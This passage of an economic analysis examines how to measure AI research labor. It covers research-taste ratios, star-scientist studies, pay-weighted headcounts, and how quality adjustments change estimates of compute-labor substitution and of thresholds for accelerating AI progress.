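The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, needed a similar figure for AI researchers. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) separates coding from research taste, which here also includes setting research directions and interpreting experiments. The group assumed that taste is lognormally distributed and that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has 3.7 times as much taste as the median researcher. Under that assumption, a researcher at the 90th percentile would have about 1.7 times as much as the median.

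Taste here means the value a researcher gets from a given amount of compute for experiments. Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, explains in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that someone with five times better taste gets five times as much value from the same compute. The 3.7 therefore compares value for the same compute, not total contributions. A researcher with 3.7 times the median taste who also gets twice as many experiments done contributes 7.4 times as much as the median researcher.

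#### The survey

The group has no direct measurements of taste. Lifland told AXRP that the group estimated the gap between the median and the best researcher mostly by surveying people, because staff at AI companies have at least some intuition about it. *AI 2027* had used a similar figure, about 3.

The group also used a survey with 12 respondents to check its assumption that taste is lognormally distributed. If it is, each additional standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor. The group compared the growth in taste per standard deviation from the 90th percentile to the top with the growth per standard deviation from the median to the top. The ratio of the two should be 1. The median ratio was 1.01 if "the top" meant the best of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 if it meant the best of 100.

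The answers fit the lognormal shape well, but that isn't evidence for the ratio of 3.7, since a ratio of 30 could have the same shape. Twelve people is also a very small sample. Nobody has given the same compute to a lab's best and median researchers and compared the results, so respondents had to rely on impressions, which may partly reflect fame, seniority or even pay. If they do, the survey is not a fully independent check on pay.

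#### Why 3.7 is so much lower than the ratio among professors

Professors differ in total productivity, not just in taste, so one would expect a larger ratio. Hiring also narrows the differences within a leading lab, because the lab picks its staff from the top of the field.

Suppose a lab hired only from the most productive 1 percent of a population in which the 90th percentile is 29 times as productive as the 10th. The best of 1,000 recruits would be about 9 times as productive as the median recruit, while the best of 1,000 people from the whole population would be nearly 60 times as productive as the median person. Real labs make hiring mistakes and also employ people for other skills, so their ratio of best to median would fall in between. Ratios of 50 among professors and below 10 inside a lab could therefore both be right.

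#### Leaders who set direction for everyone

The model calculates a company's taste as the average of its researchers' taste. One reader objected that a few top people probably contribute far more than their share of this average, because they decide what everyone else works on. The group replied that it had planned to replace the average but had not done so in time.

The estimated effect of a lab's leaders depends heavily on how individual researchers' taste is combined into the lab's taste. Suppose a lab has 997 researchers with a taste of 1 and three leaders with a taste of 3.7. If the lab's taste is the average, replacing the leaders with ordinary researchers lowers it by only 0.8 percent. Suppose instead that the value of each experiment depends equally on the direction the leaders set and on the researcher's own choices, so that the lab's taste is the square root of the product of the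 leaders' taste and the researchers' taste. Replacing the leaders would then lower it by 48 percent.

The leaders have the same ability in both cases, but different amounts of the lab's work pass through their decisions. Part of that influence comes from the job. Another person with a taste of 3.7 who directed nobody would add very little.

### How much of the work would the top 1 percent do?

A lognormal distribution lets us turn a ratio between two people into a share of total output. Let $r$ be the output of a researcher three standard deviations above the median, divided by the median researcher's output. The spread of the distribution is then

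$$\sigma = \frac{\ln r}{3}$$

and the top 1 percent of researchers produce a share of the total equal to

$$\text{share} = \Phi(\sigma - 2.33)$$

where $\Phi$ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. For the top 10 percent, 1.28 replaces 2.33. The table gives the results. It is an illustration, not an estimate for any lab, because nobody knows the right value of $r$ or whether the lognormal shape holds at the top.

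| Top researcher's output relative to the median | $\sigma$ | Share from the top 1 percent | Share from the top 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 0.44 | 3% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.77 | 6% | 30% |
| 30 | 1.13 | 12% | 44% |
| 100 | 1.54 | 21% | 60% |

With a ratio of 3.7, a few researchers do not do most of the work. Even with a ratio of 100, the top 1 percent produce only about a fifth of the total, because the other 99 percent are so numerous. They would produce half at a ratio of about 1,000, and the top 10 percent would produce half at a ratio of about 47.

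In the toy lab, weighting researchers by pay attributes 53 percent of the labor to the top tenth. Under a lognormal distribution, the top researcher would have to be about 57 times as productive as the median for the top tenth to supply that share. With the AI Futures Project's ratio of top to median productivity, the top tenth would supply only 20 percent, so pay weights would overstate their contribution by a factor of more than 2.5.

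#### When only the best idea counts

These shares assume that a lab's output is the sum of everyone's work. If the lab can use only one training method, the best idea may matter more than the total. Suppose each person has one idea, whose value equals their productivity, and the lab uses only the best one. In a typical group of 100 researchers, the best is about 2.5 standard deviations above the median and the second best about 2.1.

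| Top researcher's output relative to the median | Loss without the top 1 percent, if ideas add up | Loss without the best of 100 researchers, if only the best idea counts |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 3% | 15% |
| 30 | 12% | 33% |
| 100 | 21% | 42% |

The best researcher now matters much more, especially when the ratio is low. If that researcher left, the loss would still be well below 100 percent, because the lab could use the second-best idea. If all the others left instead, there would be no loss, which no weighted headcount can represent.

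Luck changes this result. Suppose better researchers have more ideas, but the quality of each idea depends only on chance. A researcher who produces 3 percent of the ideas then has a 3 percent chance of producing the best one. The best researcher's chance exceeds their share of ideas only if ability also affects quality.

Outcomes can therefore be far more uneven than ability. Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that the top 0.5 percent of companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator account for more than two thirds of their total market value. If company values followed a lognormal distribution that uneven, a company three standard deviations above the median would be worth more than 8,000 times as much as the median company. Few people would conclude that its founders are 8,000 times as able, since markets, timing and early success also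 compound. AI breakthroughs also depend on factors other than ability, so the researcher behind one may receive a huge offer without being likely to produce another.

### Is it the person or the team?

A researcher's past output cannot show how much of that work would have happened without them. To estimate this, economists have looked for events that remove a scientist for reasons unrelated to colleagues' work.

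#### Scientists who died

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent on average and did not recover. The decline depended more on whether a collaborator had worked on similar ideas than on whether they had worked nearby. This suggests that collaborators lost a source of ideas, not just a well-connected friend.

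An effect of this size is small for each collaborator but can add up. If a star has 50 collaborators and each loses 6 percent of their output, the total loss equals the output of three average collaborators, on top of the loss of the star's own work. A count of the star's own papers would miss this contribution to other people's output. However, the study measures only the effect on others, so it provides little evidence of how productive the star was.

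#### Scientists who lost their posts

The economist Franz Waldinger studied the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome academics from German universities, which began in 1933. Some departments lost many of their best people and others lost none, so he could compare the scientists who stayed behind in both kinds of department.

In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger found no sign that physicists, chemists or mathematicians became less productive when they lost colleagues in their department, even outstanding ones. An earlier version of the paper found that losing a co-author of average quality reduced a scientist's output by about 12.5 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry. Stars therefore seem to matter much more to their co-authors than to other colleagues in their department.

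For whole departments, the loss was larger and lasted longer. Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, four times as much as losing 10 percent of its buildings. Departments recovered from the bombing within decades, but the effect of the dismissals persisted. Losing star scientists was especially harmful. A modern AI lab depends far more on its equipment than a 1930s mathematics department did, so the result may not apply to people and chips.

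#### Stars who changed employers

Job changes can show whether people perform as well at a new employer. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It with Them?*, followed about 1,000 top-ranked stock analysts at 78 investment banks between 1988 and 1996. An analyst who changes banks often covers the same companies for the same clients, so performance should hardly change if it depends only on the individual. In an earlier account of this research, Groysberg and colleagues reported that movers' performance fell by about 20 percent on average and had not fully recovered five years later.

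Some decline is likely even if the employer does not matter, because people often reach a top ranking in an unusually lucky year. But the movers also did worse than stars who stayed, who should have had similar luck. Analysts who moved with their colleagues or joined a stronger bank had no significant decline, which also suggests that the team matters.

The Economist's *Are superstars as good when they move jobs?* describes other studies suggesting that a new star can hold colleagues back. At British law firms, practice areas that hired a star did worse the following year, on average, than those that did not. Among securities analysts, a star's arrival lowered the existing team's performance, particularly that of its lower-ranked members, perhaps because the newcomer took resources and attention from them. In American biotech firms, however, stars who collaborated made their colleagues more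 productive.

The effect also depends on how much a job relies on others. In American football, wide receivers, who run complicated plays with their teammates, did worse after changing teams, but punters, who mostly kick the ball, did not. A researcher who trains large models depends on the lab's code, data and infrastructure, so is probably more like a receiver. The Economist suggests that hiring stars may still be more worthwhile in AI than elsewhere, because new knowledge is so valuable there and small numbers of people can have a large effect.

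If a fifth of a star researcher's output depends on the old team, someone who produced ten times as much as the median at one lab would produce eight times as much at the next. The ratio would be less certain but still large. A rival's offer may therefore reflect work that the researcher cannot repeat alone, which gives labs a reason to recruit small groups, as Meta did with Lucas Beyer and two colleagues.

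Productive people may also attract teams, rather than becoming productive because of them. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* reports that collaboration follows a regular pattern among scientists with the same productivity, while productivity is much less regular among scientists with the same amount of collaboration. The paper treats this asymmetry as a sign that productivity leads to collaboration. This is weaker evidence than that from sudden deaths or dismissals, because a third factor, such as a prestigious post, could increase both productivity and collaboration.

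### Why papers are weak evidence inside AI labs

Papers and citations can't show who does most of the work inside the leading AI labs, because labs keep many of their best methods secret and researchers publish much less after moving to industry. If a lab is least willing to share its most valuable ideas, its most productive researcher could be someone with no recent papers.

Shared authorship also makes it hard to tell from paper counts who did the most work. According to *Productivity of a scientist*, the total number of papers divided by the number of scientists fell over the past century, while the number of papers with each scientist's name on them stayed fairly stable. The two measures differ because more people now share each paper. A report on a new AI model may have hundreds of authors. Giving each of them credit for a full paper makes them all look equally productive, and so does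 dividing the credit equally. Lotka's rule of crediting only the senior author would give one person credit for the whole model.

Citations add information about quality, but only for published work. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to test the research taste of AI models, used how quickly papers gathered citations as its standard. It started with 200 papers on training language models by reinforcement learning, all with at least 20 citations, and kept the 38 that proposed new algorithms for reasoning tasks. AI models then had to predict from a description of each method which papers would gather citations fastest. They did poorly, but the developers call citation speed a flawed measure. A paper can gather citations because it comes from a famous lab or is easy to build on. The selection also leaves out failed projects, although avoiding those is a large part of research taste.

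### Testing research judgment directly

It would be more useful to give people the same ideas and see who picks the best ones. Baig, Joren and Benton built such a test in *TASTE* (2026), through a research program at Anthropic. They wanted to measure how well AI models judge AI safety research proposals, but first had to find out how well researchers agree with one another.

The test used 135 proposals, all written by an AI model. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, and four researchers scored each proposal. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked each researcher's judgment against those of the other pair.

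| Judgments included | Agreement with other researchers |
|---|---|
| All judgments before discussion | 53% |
| Strong-confidence judgments after discussion | 68% |
| The final 92 pairs, with scores at least two points apart | 77% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better barely more often than chance. Research taste could still be real, because one AI model wrote all the proposals, so many may have been about equally good, and some raters were judging areas outside their expertise. Misreading and ignorance of earlier work explained about a quarter of the disagreements. Another 44 percent came from differences in judgment about what would work or how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success.

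The low agreement is still a reason for caution about surveys such as the one behind the 3.7. If experienced researchers often disagree about which proposal is better, they may also disagree about which colleague chooses best. But a manager sees years of a colleague's decisions and some of their results, which is far more information than a single proposal contains.

The test has no record of which proposals would have succeeded, so it measures agreement with the researchers' choices, not accuracy. A researcher with exceptional taste who sees a flaw that everyone else has missed would get a low score. Anthropic's Fable 5, the highest-scoring AI model tested, matched the researchers' choices 60 percent of the time, but that does not show whether its other choices were worse than theirs.

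We also can't convert an agreement rate into a ratio of contributions without knowing how much the proposals differ in value. If the better of two proposals is worth 10 and the other 1, a researcher who chooses correctly 77 percent of the time gets 7.9 on average, and one who chooses correctly 60 percent of the time gets 6.4. The first researcher contributes only 24 percent more. Even a perfect judge would get 1.8 times as much as someone who flips a coin. But if one proposal in a hundred is worth 100 and the rest are worth 1, a perfect judge who can run only one of them gets 50 times as much as someone who picks at random.

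A developer of *TASTE* distinguishes safety research, where success is often hard to verify, from research with clear measures of progress. Much of the work on making AI models more capable is of the second kind, since a lab can check whether a new method reaches the same performance with less compute. A lab could therefore ask researchers at different pay levels to rank proposed experiments before running them, and compare the rankings with the results. It would have to include some experiments that its leaders had rejected, because otherwise it could identify only their failed choices and not the good ideas they had missed.

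## How do estimates of AI progress change when labor is weighted by pay?

Economists use figures for research labor to study whether a lab that cannot get more compute could compensate with more labor, and whether algorithms improve faster than the effort behind them grows. Weighting labor by pay probably doesn't change the answer about compute, which is already uncertain for other reasons, but it can easily change the answer about algorithms.

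### How Whitfill and Wu used pay

Whitfill and Wu used pay to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor. If pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, and labs respond by using 2 percent more compute per employee, the elasticity is 2. An elasticity above 1 means that labs can largely replace either input with the other, while an elasticity below 1 means that a shortage of one limits how much they can gain from adding more of the other.

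The elasticity matters most if AI systems learn to do researchers' work, because a lab with a fixed stock of chips would then have far more labor. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the pace of progress depends on research effort raised to the power λ and on the current quality of algorithms raised to the power φ. If the elasticity is above 1, progress can explode when φ + λ exceeds 1, which they consider possible. If it is below 1, progress can explode only if φ alone exceeds 1. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

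They assume that each lab picks the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the research it wants to do. This gives an equation they can estimate:

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r}$$

*K* is research compute, *H* is headcount, *w* is average pay, *r* is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity.

The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. For 13 of them, Whitfill and Wu divided the pay reported in the accounts of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018) by headcount. For the other 14, they looked for the salary of a mid-level researcher in H-1B records, Levels.fyi, Glassdoor, job postings, news reports and the Chinese recruitment site BOSS Zhipin. They took each lab's training compute from its published models and set research compute at a third of that in every year, based on a single report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

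Whitfill and Wu's main estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is 2.58. At that value, a lab that saw pay double relative to the price of compute would use six times as much compute per employee. They also tried a version in which experiments must grow along with the largest models, so that labs need a certain number of near-frontier experiments and not just a certain amount of compute. This version gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

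The two estimates conflict because compute became much cheaper relative to pay, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive as models grew. Labs spent a shrinking share of their research money on staff. If the input is measured in chips, labs seem to have readily shifted from labor to compute as compute got cheaper. But they seem to have kept buying experiments at rising prices because they could not do without them, if experiments are the input instead.

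| Version | Compute and labor | Frontier experiments and labor |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Only pay differences linked to local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar across these checks. That seems to overstate the similarity, because the 0.89 estimate is below 1 and the main estimate is above 1.

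The estimates for frontier experiments are also weak because they assume that research compute is always a third of training compute. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so headcount is the only research input that varies. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs, which would make research compute nine times training compute instead of a third of it. An error of that size would be harmless if it were the same every year, but there is no particular reason to think it was.

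### Why a constant 40 percent cancels out

Most of the pay records that Whitfill and Wu used to fill the gaps show only salary, so they assumed that salary is 40 percent of total compensation. If *S* is salary and *s* is its share of the total, then pay is *S*/*s*, and the pay term in the equation becomes

$$\sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} = \sigma \ln\frac{S}{r} - \sigma \ln s$$

If *s* stays the same, the last term is the same every year and becomes part of the constant. The estimate of σ is then the same whether the true share is 40 or 60 percent. The share can also differ between labs without affecting the estimate, because Whitfill and Wu give each lab its own constant.

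Using salary to measure pay distorts the estimated elasticity of substitution between labor and compute if salary's share of total pay changes. Suppose the price of compute falls by 90 percent while a lab's typical salary stays at $400,000. Salary rises tenfold relative to the price of compute, and with an elasticity of 2.58, compute per employee rises about 380-fold. If salary also fell from 40 to 20 percent of total pay, then total pay rose from $1 million to $2 million, a 20-fold increase relative to the price of compute. The same 380-fold rise in compute per employee then implies an elasticity of only 1.99. If the share fell to 10 percent, the elasticity would be 1.61.

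Recent figures suggest that the share can vary widely between companies. At OpenAI, average equity of $1.5 million and a median research salary of about $360,000 would make salary roughly 19 percent of the total. At Anthropic, everything except equity made up 37 percent of staff costs in the third quarter of 2026, close to the assumed 40 percent.

Switching between sources can cause a similar error. OpenAI's pay figures come from its accounts up to 2018 and from salary records after that. The accounts average over all staff, while the salary records cover only researchers. If researchers earn 50 percent more than the average employee, OpenAI's pay would appear to jump 50 percent in 2019 even if nobody's pay changed. This probably does not explain the main result, because the DeepMind data come almost entirely from accounts and give a similar estimate, 2.30.

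### Adding researcher quality to the equation

Whitfill and Wu treat all employees as equally good. We can relax that assumption by letting *q* stand for the average quality of a lab's staff, so that *H* people supply *qH* units of effective labor. The result below is a derivation from their model, not something they report. Research effort becomes

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)(qH)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

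where γ sets the relative importance of compute. A lab has the cheapest mix when another dollar spent on staff adds as much research as another dollar spent on compute. Because each new employee adds *q* units of labor, this requires

$$\frac{w}{r} = q \, \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma} \left(\frac{K}{qH}\right)^{1/\sigma}$$

Raising both sides to the power σ, taking logarithms and solving for *K*/*H* gives

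$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + (1-\sigma)\ln q$$

The new term combines two effects of quality. If a lab's staff become twice as good for the same pay, each unit of effective labor costs half as much, so the lab uses less compute per unit. But each person now supplies two units and can use more compute. The two effects cancel when σ is 1. When σ is above 1, the first effect is larger, so compute per employee falls.

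#### What happens if quality is left out

Suppose that quality rises by δ percent whenever pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. An analyst who leaves out quality will then estimate

$$\hat\sigma = \sigma + (1-\sigma)\delta, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \hat\sigma - 1 = (1-\delta)(\sigma - 1)$$

If δ is between 0 and 1, the estimate is on the same side of 1 as the true elasticity, but closer to 1. If δ is exactly 1, the estimate is 1 whatever the true elasticity. If δ is greater than 1, meaning quality rises more than proportionally, the estimate is on the opposite side of 1 from the true elasticity.

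The table reverses the calculation and shows the true elasticity implied by each of three estimates from Whitfill and Wu. The version with frontier experiments has the same quality term, but its δ must describe how quality changes with training compute held fixed.

| Rise in quality per 1 percent rise in *w*/*r* | If the estimate is 2.58 | If the estimate is 0.89 | If the estimate is −0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
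| 0 | 2.58 | 0.89 | −0.10 |
| 0.1 percent | 2.76 | 0.88 | −0.23 |
| 0.25 percent | 3.11 | 0.86 | −0.47 |
| 0.5 percent | 4.17 | 0.79 | −1.21 |

The values near the top of the table are the most plausible because *w*/*r* rose mainly through cheaper chips. For example, if pay doubled while the price of compute fell by 90 percent, *w*/*r* would rise 20-fold. Even if quality doubled along with pay, δ would be only 0.23, and the main estimate would rise from 2.58 to about 3.06.

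Correcting for quality in this way would therefore move the two conflicting estimates further apart. It would also make the −0.10 estimate more negative, and values below zero are already impossible. A quality correction could raise that estimate to zero only if staff got slightly worse as they became more expensive relative to compute, which could happen if labs grew so fast that they had to hire weaker people.

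Whitfill and Wu's last check hints at the size of the bias. It uses only pay differences that follow local wages for skilled workers, which removes the bias if local wages don't affect the quality of a lab's staff. The main estimate rises from 2.58 to 2.77, as expected, but the change is smaller than the standard error of about 0.3. The estimate for frontier experiments moves the other way, toward 1.

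#### The same bias in the US economy

Economists have met this problem before when estimating the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. Antràs (2004), in *Is the U.S. Aggregate Production Function Cobb-Douglas?*, used data for the US private sector from 1948 to 1998. His estimates were very close to 1 when he assumed that technology improved capital and labor equally, but most were between 0.6 and 0.9 when he allowed their efficiency to grow at different rates.

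One of Antràs's equations has the same form as the quality-adjusted equation, but with a steady trend in place of ln *q*. He could not observe efficiency, so he assumed that it grew at a constant rate. Some such assumption is necessary, because earlier work had proved that data on prices and quantities alone cannot separate substitution from changes in efficiency. A steady trend would be less useful for AI labs, because compute prices have fallen so steadily that, with 27 observations, an analyst could hardly tell the effect of the trend from the effect of prices.

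Pay could take the place of the trend. If quality is proportional to *w* raised to some power *b*, the equation becomes

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \text{constant} + \left[\sigma + b(1-\sigma)\right]\ln w - \sigma \ln r$$

σ can now be estimated from how compute per employee responds to compute prices, and, given σ, *b* can be estimated from how it responds to pay. With a σ of 2.58, a 1 percent rise in pay would raise compute per employee by 2.58 percent if *b* is 0, by 1.79 percent if *b* is 0.5 and by 1 percent if *b* is 1. Whitfill and Wu include only the ratio of pay to compute prices, *w*/*r*, which forces the two to have effects of the same size. Estimating the effects separately would be an easy test, although a general rise in market pay would look like a rise in quality.

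#### Good taste may act like extra compute

The derivation assumes that one excellent researcher is equivalent to several ordinary ones. Research taste may work differently, because someone who chooses better experiments gets more out of each chip. If quality multiplies *K* instead of *H*, the quality term becomes (σ − 1) ln *q*, which has the opposite sign, and leaving out quality pushes the estimate away from 1. With a δ of 0.25, the estimate of 2.58 would then imply a true elasticity of 2.27 instead of 3.11.

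If better researchers are equally better in both ways, the two terms cancel and the original equation is correct. We can't tell the direction of the bias without knowing what the best researchers are good at, but no value of δ between 0 and 1 lowers the main estimate below 1.

### If headcount doubles and average pay triples

Quality matters more for comparisons between years. Suppose a lab doubles its headcount while average pay, after inflation, triples. Its payroll is then six times as large. Some of the higher pay may reflect better people, and the rest is a higher price for the same people. One way to divide it is to assume that

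$$q = (\text{relative pay})^b$$

where relative pay is average pay divided by its level in the first year. If *b* is 0, pay tells us nothing about quality, and effective labor doubles with headcount. If *b* is 1, pay and quality rise in proportion, and effective labor grows sixfold with payroll.

The table also shows how much of the lab's progress is not explained by growth in effective labor, assuming the lab produces eight times as much research as before. In the fourth column, research output is proportional to effective labor. In the last column, labor has a weight of one third, so output grows with the cube root of effective labor. This weight matches the estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models.

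| *b* | Rise in average quality | Rise in effective labor | Left to explain if labor is the only input | Left to explain if labor has a weight of one third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times | 2.0 times | 4.0 times | 6.3 times |
| 0.25 | 1.3 times | 2.6 times | 3.0 times | 5.8 times |
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 3.5 times | 2.3 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.75 | 2.3 times | 4.6 times | 1.8 times | 4.8 times |
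| 1 | 3.0 times | 6.0 times | 1.3 times | 4.4 times |

If labor is treated as the only input, more and better staff explain nearly all of the progress when *b* is 1, but when *b* is 0, a fourfold gain has to come from something else, such as more compute, AI assistance or an unusually fruitful line of research. If labor has a weight of only one third, other causes have to explain at least a 4.4-fold gain whatever *b* is.

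Anthropic's personnel expenses rose 5.9-fold in a year while its headcount rose about 2.7-fold. The same method implies that its effective labor grew between 2.7-fold and 5.9-fold, or about 4-fold if *b* is 0.5. Most of the extra cost was equity, so the lower half of that range is more believable.

#### Choosing a value for *b*

Comparisons of colleagues give a rough idea of *b*. The AI Futures Project's ratio for research taste is 3.7. If someone who contributes 3.7 times as much as a colleague earns ten times as much, *b* is 0.57. In Anson Ho's example of a lab with ten experiments, a researcher with 1.5 times as many insights could earn 11 times as much, which implies a *b* of 0.17. *b* can exceed 1 where employers compress pay, as they did in Shockley's laboratories.

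An analyst can't simply apply these values to changes over time, because a general rise in market pay distorts comparisons between years, although it cancels out when comparing colleagues. If competition doubled the pay of equally good researchers while the lab's average pay tripled, relative pay would have risen only 1.5-fold. Effective labor would then have grown 2- to 3-fold, or 2.5-fold with a *b* of 0.57. To estimate how much competition raised pay, the analyst needs a price index for researchers of constant quality.

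### Effects on estimates of acceleration

Tadepalli's ratio of efficiency growth to staff growth is 1.07, just above the 1 required for an acceleration driven by software alone. The ratio would fall below 1 if average staff quality rose by more than about 6 percent a year. If the labs hired so quickly that average quality fell by 10 percent a year, the ratio would be 1.22.

Other studies also count compute as a research input, so labor quality affects their estimates less. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use growth of 0.85 for labor, 1.3 for compute and 1.1 for algorithms, with a weight of about two thirds on compute. The ratio of algorithmic progress to the weighted growth of inputs is then 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes the ratio 1.

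The next table shows how these three ratios would change if real pay had risen by a hypothetical 50 percent a year. The calculation for Cunningham and colleagues gives labor a weight of one third because they do not know the true shares of spending.

| Ratio of progress to research inputs | Weight on labor | *b* = 0 | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | All | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
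| Ho and Whitfill | One third | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | One third | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

With a *b* of 1, labor in Tadepalli's calculation would grow by 1.27 log points a year, above the range of 0.64 to 1.15 used in the paper's simulations. The simulations therefore do not fully allow for a large rise in quality. Tadepalli's other condition, which concerns how fast AI takes over new research tasks, would still hold after the same correction, though its ratio would fall from 3.45 to 2.35.

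The correction would not change the main conclusion of Cunningham and colleagues either. They measure model ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and calculate that progress becomes self-sustaining if a one-point gain raises research effort by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate the effect at 9 percent. With a *b* of 1 and pay rising by 50 percent a year, the correction would raise the threshold to about 17 percent.

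Faster growth in researcher quality lowers all these ratios because past progress then took more effort than headcount measures. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the same kind of ratio in three fields of AI research. If true inputs in those fields grew 20 percent faster than measured inputs, the lowest estimate would fall to 1, the point at which progress stops accelerating.

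### Pay that already includes AI agents

These calculations get harder once researchers direct AI agents. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that AI systems completed 26 percent of Anthropic's R&D work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. Researchers who can direct many agents well are worth more to a lab, and competition for them can raise their pay even if their own abilities have not changed. Epoch AI expects the largest gains to go to researchers with deep intuition and years of management experience.

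*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theoretical paper, models a job as a set of tasks that people do by hand and chains of tasks that AI carries out under their management. Each kind of work has its own base wage, and the job's pay is the sum of both, so a salary in this model includes a payment for managing AI.

Suppose a researcher who earns $1 million supplies one unit of research labor. With AI agents, the same person supplies three units, worth $3 million to the lab. Running the agents costs $1 million, and competition raises the researcher's pay to $2 million.

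| Method of counting | Calculation | Units of labor |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 1 | 1 |
| Pay-weighted headcount | $2 million ÷ $1 million | 2 |
| Headcount plus the work that agents add | 1 + 2 | 3 |
| Pay-weighted headcount plus the cost of running agents | 2 + 1 | 3 |
| Pay-weighted headcount plus the work that agents add | 2 + 2 | 4 |

The last method gives four units of labor when the lab has only three. Agents add two units, and the researcher's raise already reflects one of them, so the method counts that unit twice.

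An analyst can avoid double counting by counting people without the raise and adding everything the agents contribute, or by counting both people and agents at what the lab pays for them. Cunningham and colleagues take the second approach in their growth formula. Whitfill and Wu add AI copies to human headcount in their model of the future, which also avoids double counting as long as nobody weights the headcount by 2026 pay. Double counting shouldn't affect their elasticity estimates either, since those end in 2024 and hardly change without that year.

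Agents can also distort comparisons within a lab. If they raise everyone's output and pay by the same percentage, the ratios between researchers stay the same. But if a $10 million researcher's pay doubles and a $1 million researcher's rises by half, the ratio goes from 10 to 13.3. The new ratio correctly compares what each researcher now contributes with their agents, but it overstates the difference between the people themselves. An analyst who also credits each researcher with their agents' work will count the extra difference twice.

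Pay could also fall even as the job produces more research, if agents take over tasks that a researcher used to do by hand and many people can manage those agents. Weights based on pay from before 2025 would avoid both problems, but they would miss any change in researchers' own abilities since then.

### Adjusting for quality without using pay

Several studies from 2026 adjust research labor for quality, but they apply the adjustment to AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues count all human researchers equally and count AI researchers as $K C^{\gamma}$, where *K* is the compute that runs them, *C* is the models' capability and γ sets the value of capability relative to quantity. Older studies imply that a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index is equivalent to having 16 to 35 percent more AI researchers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so one copy of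 it would count as between 11 and about 120 copies of the older model. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the evidence for γ is out of date and combines studies of different tasks.

*TasteVal* (2026) directly measures research taste, one part of researcher quality. It gives AI systems eight new research problems, on topics such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models, and compares the systems with human experts. To separate taste from coding skill, one AI system designs the experiments and interprets the results while another writes the code. A researcher with twice the baseline's taste reaches the baseline's score in half the time on the same hardware.

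That unit suits a model of research better than pay does, because it does not depend on share prices, bargaining or how much money a lab has. It also treats taste as a multiplier on compute, and in that case the quality term in Whitfill and Wu's equation changes sign. A lab could estimate *b* by giving the same problems to its own staff at different pay levels and comparing differences in taste with differences in pay. The estimate would cover only the design and interpretation of experiments, not skills such as choosing problems to work on or leading a team.
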